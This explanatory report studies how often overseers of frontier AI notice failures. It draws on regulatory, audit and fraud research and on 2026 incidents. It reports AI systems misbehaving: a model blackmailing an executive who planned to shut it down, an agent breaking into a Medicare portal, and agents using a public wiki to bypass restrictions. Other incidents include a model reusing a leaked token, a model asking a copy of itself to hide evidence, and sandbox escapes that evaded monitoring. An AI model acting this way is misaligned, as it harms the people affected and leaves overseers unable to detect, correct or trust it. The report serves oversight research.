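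Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in the audited villages. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests that some replaced one kind of corruption with another.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms had a measurable effect on missing spending overall. Invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers had a personal reason to check their pay. They had no effect on missing materials, which each villager could leave to others to check, and materials made up most of the cost. The comment forms reduced losses only where schools, rather than the village government, distributed them.

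Olken's results can guide AI oversight only by analogy, because engineers can measure gravel much more easily than evaluators can measure a model's dangers. Still, the comment forms suggest that a developer's staff should be able to report problems without going through the managers they may want to report. The audits suggest that developers may behave better if they know they will be examined, but may also move misconduct to places the examiners don't check.

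### Making collusion harder

Economists have studied how to design oversight when the overseers may be corrupt. In 1999, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that dividing information between regulators can make it harder for them to collude with a company.

1. Regulator A finds a problem at a developer. Hiding it is worth $10 million to the developer if regulator B has found nothing. If B has found another problem, the developer faces restrictions anyway, and hiding A's finding is worth only $4 million. The two cases are equally likely.
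2. If A can read B's files, A knows when it can demand $10 million. To keep A honest in that case, the government would have to offer a reward of at least $10 million for reporting the problem.
3. If A cannot read B's files, it has to guess. The developer would always accept a demand for $4 million. It would accept a demand for $10 million only half the time, so that demand is worth $5 million on average.
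4. If A gets nothing after a refusal, because the developer can expose the demand, a reward of just over $5 million is enough to keep A honest.

The benefit disappears if the regulators share what they know, or if a corrupt superior can read both files. Separation can also cause honest regulators to miss problems, because two minor findings can add up to a serious warning that neither regulator would recognise alone. They could reduce this risk by comparing their findings after filing them with an outside body.

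David Rahman's 2012 theory deals with the different problem of how to pay a monitor who can claim to have checked without doing so. If the people under supervision always behave well, a monitor can report good behavior without looking and be right every time. Rahman's solution is for the monitor's employer to secretly arrange occasional violations and reward the monitor for finding them.

Suppose an inspection takes effort worth $1,000 to the monitor, and the employer has arranged a violation in 5% of cases. A $30,000 bonus for each one found is worth an average of $1,500 per inspection, so a monitor who looks properly gains $500 on average. A monitor who reports that all is well without looking gains nothing. With a $2,000 fine for each false alarm, a monitor who reports a violation every time without looking would lose an average of $400.

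The scheme fails if the person who commits the arranged violation warns the monitor, who could then collect the bonus without looking for violations. The violations must also be safe to stage. An employer could plant a false entry in a test log, for example, but should not release a dangerous model to see whether anyone objects.

### Political control in the United States

A politician who can dismiss several overseers can make them all hold back without breaking any law. This is a shared cause of failure even if every official involved is honest.

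For 90 years, US law limited the president's power to remove the leaders of many agencies. In a 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress later gave similar protection to dozens of other commissions.

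In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional. The court also overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection.

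The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

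The Court considers an agency to be using executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf. A federal AI regulator that could order a developer to stop would almost certainly hold such power, so Congress probably couldn't protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal. Congress may still be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tests and advises, but that body couldn't order a developer to stop.

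An assessor should still count federal agencies separately for ordinary technical mistakes, because a president's power to dismiss their leaders doesn't make them misread the same data. For decisions that matter to the White House, it is safer to group them together. Suppose three agencies each miss 10% of dangers independently, and a president would also stop all three from acting in 5% of cases. The share of dangers that gets past all three rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Adding a fourth agency under the same president would barely change this. Adding a state regulator outside the president's control would cut it to about 1%, even if the regulator missed 20% of dangers, provided its misses were independent.

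Federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss, also remain a separate check, though they usually act late. Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Such rules could stop a president's appointees from misusing an agency, but they wouldn't make a reluctant agency act. They might make inaction easier, because a president could leave seats empty until the commission had too few members to decide anything.

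### A European comparison

European Union law gives more protection to data protection authorities, some of which have acted against AI companies. A country may dismiss a member of its authority only if they commit serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions of the job. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each authority must have its own staff and a separate public budget.

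At the end of 2011, Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, nearly three years before his term was due to end, and gave the work to a new authority with a different head. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, under an earlier version of these rules. It reasoned that the threat of early removal could lead an overseer to obey politicians in advance. The ruling came only months before Jóri's term would have ended, and he did not get the post back.

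Hungary's government therefore faced a legal barrier that a US president no longer faces with the FTC, but the commissioner still lost the job. An assessor should ask whether dismissing an overseer would be lawful and how quickly a court could reinstate them.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, has weaker protection. It is a department of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry. Commissioners are not allowed to take instructions from national governments, but the office's staff answer to the Commission's leaders.

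### The case for political control

A serious argument for letting elected leaders dismiss regulators is that regulators make choices that affect millions of people, yet voters can't remove them. If a president controls the regulators, voters know whom to blame. The Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The Court also argued that freeing an agency from the president often makes it more dependent on Congress.

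Political control can even correct a common failure, the capture of a regulator by the industry it oversees. If the captured regulator is a commission whose members serve seven-year terms, a newly elected president who can dismiss them could correct the problem years sooner than one who has to wait for their terms to end.

Slaughter, by contrast, told NPR that it was vital to preserve the FTC's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice, and noted that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known the president would control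 them.

The democratic argument is strongest for questions of value, such as how much risk a country should accept in return for better medicines. It is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because an election can't settle them. One way to respect both points is to let elected leaders decide whether to stop a model, while evaluators they can't dismiss publish their findings. A leader could still ignore a warning, but the public would know about it.

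### Evidence about overseers of AI

No one has been publicly shown to have bribed or threatened an official, evaluator or committee member into approving a dangerous AI system. This is only weak reassurance, because both sides of a successful bribe have reason to keep it secret and because, until recently, few overseers of AI could make a decision worth bribing them for.

Other kinds of pressure have also been made public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner for technology, from entering the country. It accused him of pressing American platforms to censor speech, so the dispute was about online content, not AI safety. But other officials who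 regulate American technology companies may have concluded that they could be barred too.

AI systems have also made threats in tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

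There is too little evidence for an assessor to estimate the probability of bribery or threats reliably, but the assessor can still find out how many people would have to give in to them for the checks to fail. For each check, the assessor should record who could block a warning, who could dismiss the people running the check and who could replace them. If the same person has any of these powers over several checks, the assessor should work out what protection would remain if that person wanted all of them to fail.

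## Measuring how often failures of oversight are noticed

A successful bribe usually leaves no record of a failure, and neither does a danger that every overseer overlooks. If F failures happen and people notice a share d of them, the record will contain only about F × d failures. Two recorded failures could mean that there were two and people noticed both, or that there were 40 and people noticed one in 20.

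A quiet record can even be a bad sign. Compare two invented sets of overseers:

| | Good oversight | Blind oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses in a year | 2 | 30 |
| Share that anyone notices | 80% | 2% |
| Average number recorded | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a year with none on record | 20% | 55% |

If misses occur independently of one another, a spotless year is 2.7 times as likely under the blind overseers.

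Better detection makes a developer's safety record look worse at first. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety problems. If the process works, the number of recorded incidents could rise even while the company's agents behave better. Ranking developers by their published incidents would therefore penalise those that looked hardest for problems.

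To estimate d, an assessor needs a count of failures that doesn't depend on the overseers having noticed them.

### Sham companies and smuggled weapons

In a covert test, the testers create the dangers themselves, so they know how many there were to catch. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested controls on radioactive materials this way several times. In 2007 its investigators obtained a real licence for an invented company, then altered the licence so they could arrange to buy a dangerous quantity. A member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that July, "We've fixed the problem," according to KPBS (2007).

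GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second attempt. Investigators set up three companies, leased empty premises and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. Officials visited all three and refused licences to two. The third company got one after the official accepted its assurances without looking closely. GAO then altered that licence and got commitments from sellers for more material than the original allowed. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. Two sellers shipped the material, which GAO refused on delivery. A third order failed because someone spotted the fake, as the NRC pointed out in its reply.

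| Test | Result | What happened to the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2007: an invented company applies | Licence granted | The NRC began requiring visits to unknown applicants |
| 2016: three invented companies apply | One licence granted | The NRC trained officials and, in 2019, tightened its rules for the visits |
| 2022: three orders with forged licences | Two sellers shipped | Sellers still did not have to check these licences with a regulator in March 2026 |

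The visits introduced after the first test caught two of the three sham companies in the second, so this fix partly worked. The forgery problem lasted much longer. GAO showed in 2006 and 2007 that people could misuse paper licences, and in 2016 it recommended that sellers verify them. The NRC's staff drafted a rule, but by March 2024 the commissioners had split two to two on whether to propose it. Because a failure can be noticed without being fixed, an assessor should record the two separately.

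A few tests can prove that a weakness exists, but they are too few to measure how often overseers miss it. If one of three test applications gets past them, that result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

In 2015, auditors working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry weapons and simulated explosives through airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Washington Times (2015) reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, but the official results are secret. If the reported count is right, the screeners' miss rate was between 88% and 99%, allowing for chance.

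The TSA objected, in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, that the tests covered only one part of aviation security. It was right, since intelligence work and locked cockpit doors also protect aircraft. But the inspector general, John Roth, rejected the suggestion that his testers were unusually skilled. In *TSA* (Roth, 2015), he told Congress that they were ordinary auditors without special training, that the results were the same at all eight airports, and that some layers of security at the checkpoint were missing.

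GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* reports that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated TSA tests that airport staff had run on their colleagues. The TSA put this down partly to staff failing to keep their tests secret. It then created a headquarters team to repeat some local tests and told airports not to use their own workers as testers. The TSA still chose its tests poorly. Its 2016 risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for trusted travellers, but only one of the following year's 30 test scenarios used those lanes.

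In 2015, within 24 hours of the first results, the Secretary of Homeland Security had called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan. Changes to training, procedures and leadership followed. But The Hill reported GAO's finding that, by September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that its own inspectors had put through a new process for fixing them. Spending does not prove that a problem has been fixed, either. Roth said that his office had found no improvement in the screening of checked baggage between 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million of investment, and only a repeat of the test could have shown this.

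### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Because nobody can plant sham frauds in the accounts of thousands of companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used an event that made people look harder at some companies than at others. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to search for problems they might later be blamed for, and investors and journalists were suspicious of anything Andersen had approved.

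In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the three economists assumed that Andersen's clients had been about as likely as other companies to commit fraud. The extra frauds that came to light among them then show how much ordinary scrutiny misses elsewhere:

d ≤ share of companies exposed under ordinary scrutiny ÷ share exposed under intense scrutiny

If, to use invented figures, ordinary scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of companies and intense scrutiny exposed it at 9%, d would be at most one third. The study also found one third, which implies that about 10% of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%).

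The true share of frauds detected could be lower than one third, because even the intense scrutiny probably missed some. It would be higher if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found that they did not have to correct their accounts more often than the clients of other large auditors.

An earlier study by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Of the cases that did not come out through the companies' own leaders, employees exposed about 17%, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 7%. A list of official checks would have left out many of those who exposed fraud, including employees and journalists.

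Employees had little to gain from speaking up. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim part of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards can raise d.

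### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

Two reviewers who search the same records separately can estimate how many faults neither has found. If the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second found half of the faults the first found. If the reviewers work independently, the second probably found about half of all the faults, so there are about 30. Together they have found 25, which leaves about 5 unseen.

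With n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap, the estimate is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to find the same faults. Let a and b be the shares of faults that each reviewer finds, and Cov the covariance between their chances of finding a given fault. On average, the overlap is N × (ab + Cov), so the formula gives roughly:

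N × ab ÷ (ab + Cov)

Suppose there are 100 faults, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 52, and about 39 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 70. Together the reviewers have found 65, so they would conclude that about 5 remain, when the true number is 35. Nearly all of the unseen faults are hard ones.

In the worst case, both reviewers search with the same AI model and flag exactly the same 20 faults. The formula then gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20 faults, so the reviewers appear to have missed none. If the reviewers instead specialise in different kinds of fault, their lists overlap little and the estimate is too high. An assessor should normally treat the result as a minimum, and be most suspicious of it when the lists agree closely.

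### How long the Medicare breach went unnoticed

Incidents at AI companies now supply some dates from which to measure delay. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

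| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office has heard | About 19 September | 92 |

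OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare hack and at least another 29 to tell the agency, which it did by writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (AAP, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

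The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed to identify this new kind of incident. Australian agencies, like companies, are slow to report problems, taking about three months to report their own data breaches, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026).

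The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty to report. A deadline would also have shortened only the delay between OpenAI noticing the incident and reporting it. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of noticing, Australia might still have waited eight weeks.

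OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of its agents' past runs. Like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the Hugging Face incident led to a much more intensive search than usual, which found older failures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases critical, yet took months to discover or disclose them.

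If cases typically take three months to come out, a list published in October will lack most of those from August and September, so the drop in listed cases after June doesn't show that the agents behaved better. Assessors should compare months only after the cases from each have had the same amount of time to be reported.

The company did not always notice first:

- **The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents used a public website as a message board. Its administrator was already deleting pages on 19 June, the day of the Medicare breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The administrator may not have known whose agents had written them. OpenAI did not disclose the incident for weeks, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported.
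- **A British government test.** The UK's AI Security Institute found that an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions during the institute's own tests, according to OpenAI. In one, the model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia owned the portal but learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. None of these accounts mentions a regulator noticing first. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably what share of discoveries each kind of party makes, but as in the fraud study, the discoverers varied widely.

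### The dismissed researchers and whistleblower protection

If employees expose many of the failures that official checks miss, anything that discourages them from doing so lowers d. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

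OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It did not publish details.

In an open letter, the three researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

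Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and policies. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential material, since developers may give evaluators less access if secrets leak. But the effect on detection depends on what the remaining staff believe. If five employees see a danger and each has a 40% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, at least one will do so 92% of the time. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the figure falls to 41%.

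Evaluators inside the company could give staff another way to report oversight failures, but so far staff have limited access to them. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the critic Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

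California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to those who use it.

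The act does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients, and it does not cover contractors or employees in other roles. So it might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR even if his account is right, although other employment laws might apply. European Union law is broader. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

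### Whether anyone would notice in time

A miss is bounded only if people can notice it and respond before the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The Medicare breach seems to have done limited harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access, though this finding comes from the company's own review. Fast oversight did not limit the harm, since 83 days passed before the agency heard about the breach. If the agent had published private medical records, nobody could have reversed the harm even a day later.

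The next table assumes that a failure has the same chance of being noticed each day. One column uses a median time to notice of 54 days, taken from the Medicare case only as an illustration, and the other uses a median of one day.

| Harm becomes irreversible after | Noticed in time, median 54 days | Noticed in time, median 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 3% |
| 1 day | 1% | 50% |
| 1 week | 9% | 99% |
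| 180 days | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Faster detection helps much more when a harm takes a week to become permanent than when it takes an hour. For the fastest harms, only a check that stops the action beforehand gives much protection. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has said it will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem in its tests and automatically pause work if the problem stays unresolved. That could shorten the response considerably, but the 30 minutes start only once the problem is detected.

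A long list of repaired failures is weak evidence that overseers would also cope with a catastrophe, partly because it may still be too short to show that catastrophic failures are rare. If OpenAI's 19 published cases were a random sample of its failures, and none was catastrophic, up to 15% of its failures could still be catastrophic at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is also not random, because it contains only failures that somebody found.

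Large failures can also have different causes from small ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate mostly measured accidents such as slips and falls, and was a poor guide to whether a tower of flammable liquid might overflow. Similarly, most of the agents' known failures involve shortcuts that left traces in logs, so they are little help in judging the risk from a model that edits its logs or waits to act until nobody can stop it.

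Small failures are worth studying when they share a cause with large ones. A test environment mistakenly connected to the internet could allow a harmless download or a serious attack, and removing the connection prevents both. An assessor can use such cases to find weaknesses, but should not use the number of successful repairs to estimate the chance of surviving a disaster.

### A measurement plan for one year

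A regulator with power to demand records could measure all this within a year, starting with one or two developers.

1. **Months 1 and 2: define the failures and fix the dates.** The regulator chooses about five dangers, including at least two whose harm would be irreversible. For every incident, developers record when it happened, when someone noticed, when they told the authorities and when they stopped it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators, who may need an agent's written reasoning and its use of tools.
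2. **Months 3 to 10: run about 60 covert tests.** A team that answers to none of the bodies under test plants harmless evidence of danger, such as a false log entry showing that a monitor is off, or a warning sent to a public inbox. It draws the scenarios from the worst dangers and varies the timing. If the overseers catch 59 in a row, the regulator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of dangers like those. If they catch about half, the estimate will be accurate to within about 13 percentage points.
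3. **Months 3 to 6: have two teams review the same records.** The regulator picks the records at random, as the colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and the teams use different methods and AI tools. They hand in their lists before comparing them. The regulator reports the overlap estimate as a minimum.
4. **Months 5 to 9: search one period exhaustively.** The regulator chooses a past month at random and searches it far more thoroughly than usual. If ordinary oversight had recorded 4 failures and the search brings the total to 12, ordinary oversight noticed at most a third.
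5. **Months 3 to 12: test the routes for insiders.** An anonymous survey asks staff whether they have seen a danger they did not report, and why. The regulator also sends trial reports through each channel and times the replies. A fall in the number of real reports counts as good news only if the survey agrees.
6. **Months 10 to 12: repair and repeat.** Every weakness gets an owner and a deadline, and the testers try the failed scenarios again. The regulator publishes the counts, the delays and the weaknesses still open, holding back details that would help an attacker. Where the measured time to notice exceeds the time in which harm becomes irreversible, it requires a safeguard that acts before the harm, or restricts the activity until there is one.

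## A worked assessment: the overseers of frontier AI at the end of 2026

Suppose a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general AI models, uses an unreleased model for its own research and coding. The model evades the monitoring that should catch its misbehaviour, and the company keeps using it. Customers and most outside testers never see the model, so only a few overseers have a chance of noticing.

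### A model that evades its monitoring

OpenAI had a milder case in 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and staff saw failures that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added more monitoring. The company's managers have therefore shown that they can stop internal use when they see a problem, but the danger assessed here is that they don't see it.

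In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these attempts, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse ones too. But METR added that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. Tests of a finished model can't determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

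The harm may have no limit. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company but outside the company's controls, or tamper with the training of its successor. Either would make overseers more likely to miss later problems.

### Boards and public authorities

The board has the clearest power to stop internal use, but it learns about a model mainly from the managers it oversees. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The trust could replace directors who ignored a warning, but this would take time. It is also one step further than the board from the records of what a model did.

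OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI made an agreement with them that this committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. It is less clear whether the committee could halt the use of a model that OpenAI never plans to release. An assessor should ask whether it could, and whether the committee has ever tested its power.

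The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models that developers agree to share and cannot order anyone to stop using one. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, says that companies pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke this pledge would not be breaking the law.

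Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows the risk of self-policing. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the accord is weak because it is a voluntary pledge that outsiders can't enforce.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' cooperation, and it answers to the minister for science and technology. It has done some of the most relevant research on this danger, including the sandbox tests in which Claude Mythos 5.2 often escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm. A developer can learn from those tests that its monitoring may fail, but AISI can't use them to find out whether a model is currently evading monitoring inside a company.

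The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any public authority here. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, restrict a model's sale in Europe, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that a company uses only internally. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the rules. The formal probes of OpenAI and Anthropic that may open in December 2026 could help settle this, because both concern agents that escaped from internal tests.

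State attorneys general enforce state law, and California's law on frontier AI covers this danger almost exactly. Under that law, a critical safety incident includes a case where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

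The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies. The act does not let the attorney general order a company to stop using a model. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a model that evades detection completely would not trigger a report.

### What the embedded evaluators have agreed to

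Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, are the only outsiders who might see the model while the company is using it.

#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems. Their access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic also provides equipment and a workplace, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

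METR's first large assessment under wide access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much this distinction matters. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before the embedding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic was free to refuse any particular request. METR relied on interviews and company records. It did not get to use the unreleased models, and had not asked to.

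Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement.

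The public still learned things from the assessment that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

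#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their subjects are close to the danger assessed here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for each:

- **Apollo Research** will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
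- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A separate assessment of the monitors has preliminary agreement.
- **Transluce** will review whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
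- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal states during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and will publish some findings.

Apollo's third and fourth claims match the danger almost word for word, but they come in the second of two planned reports, and Apollo has already complained about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Even a careful study with that scope could find nothing wrong while another model evades its monitors elsewhere in the company.

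The pilots are also short. Apollo Research has four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, so an evaluator that caught 80% of the dangers arising while it was on site, but could not look back, would catch about 9% of those arising at random times over the year. Transluce can look back to some extent because it will receive many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not finalised the details.

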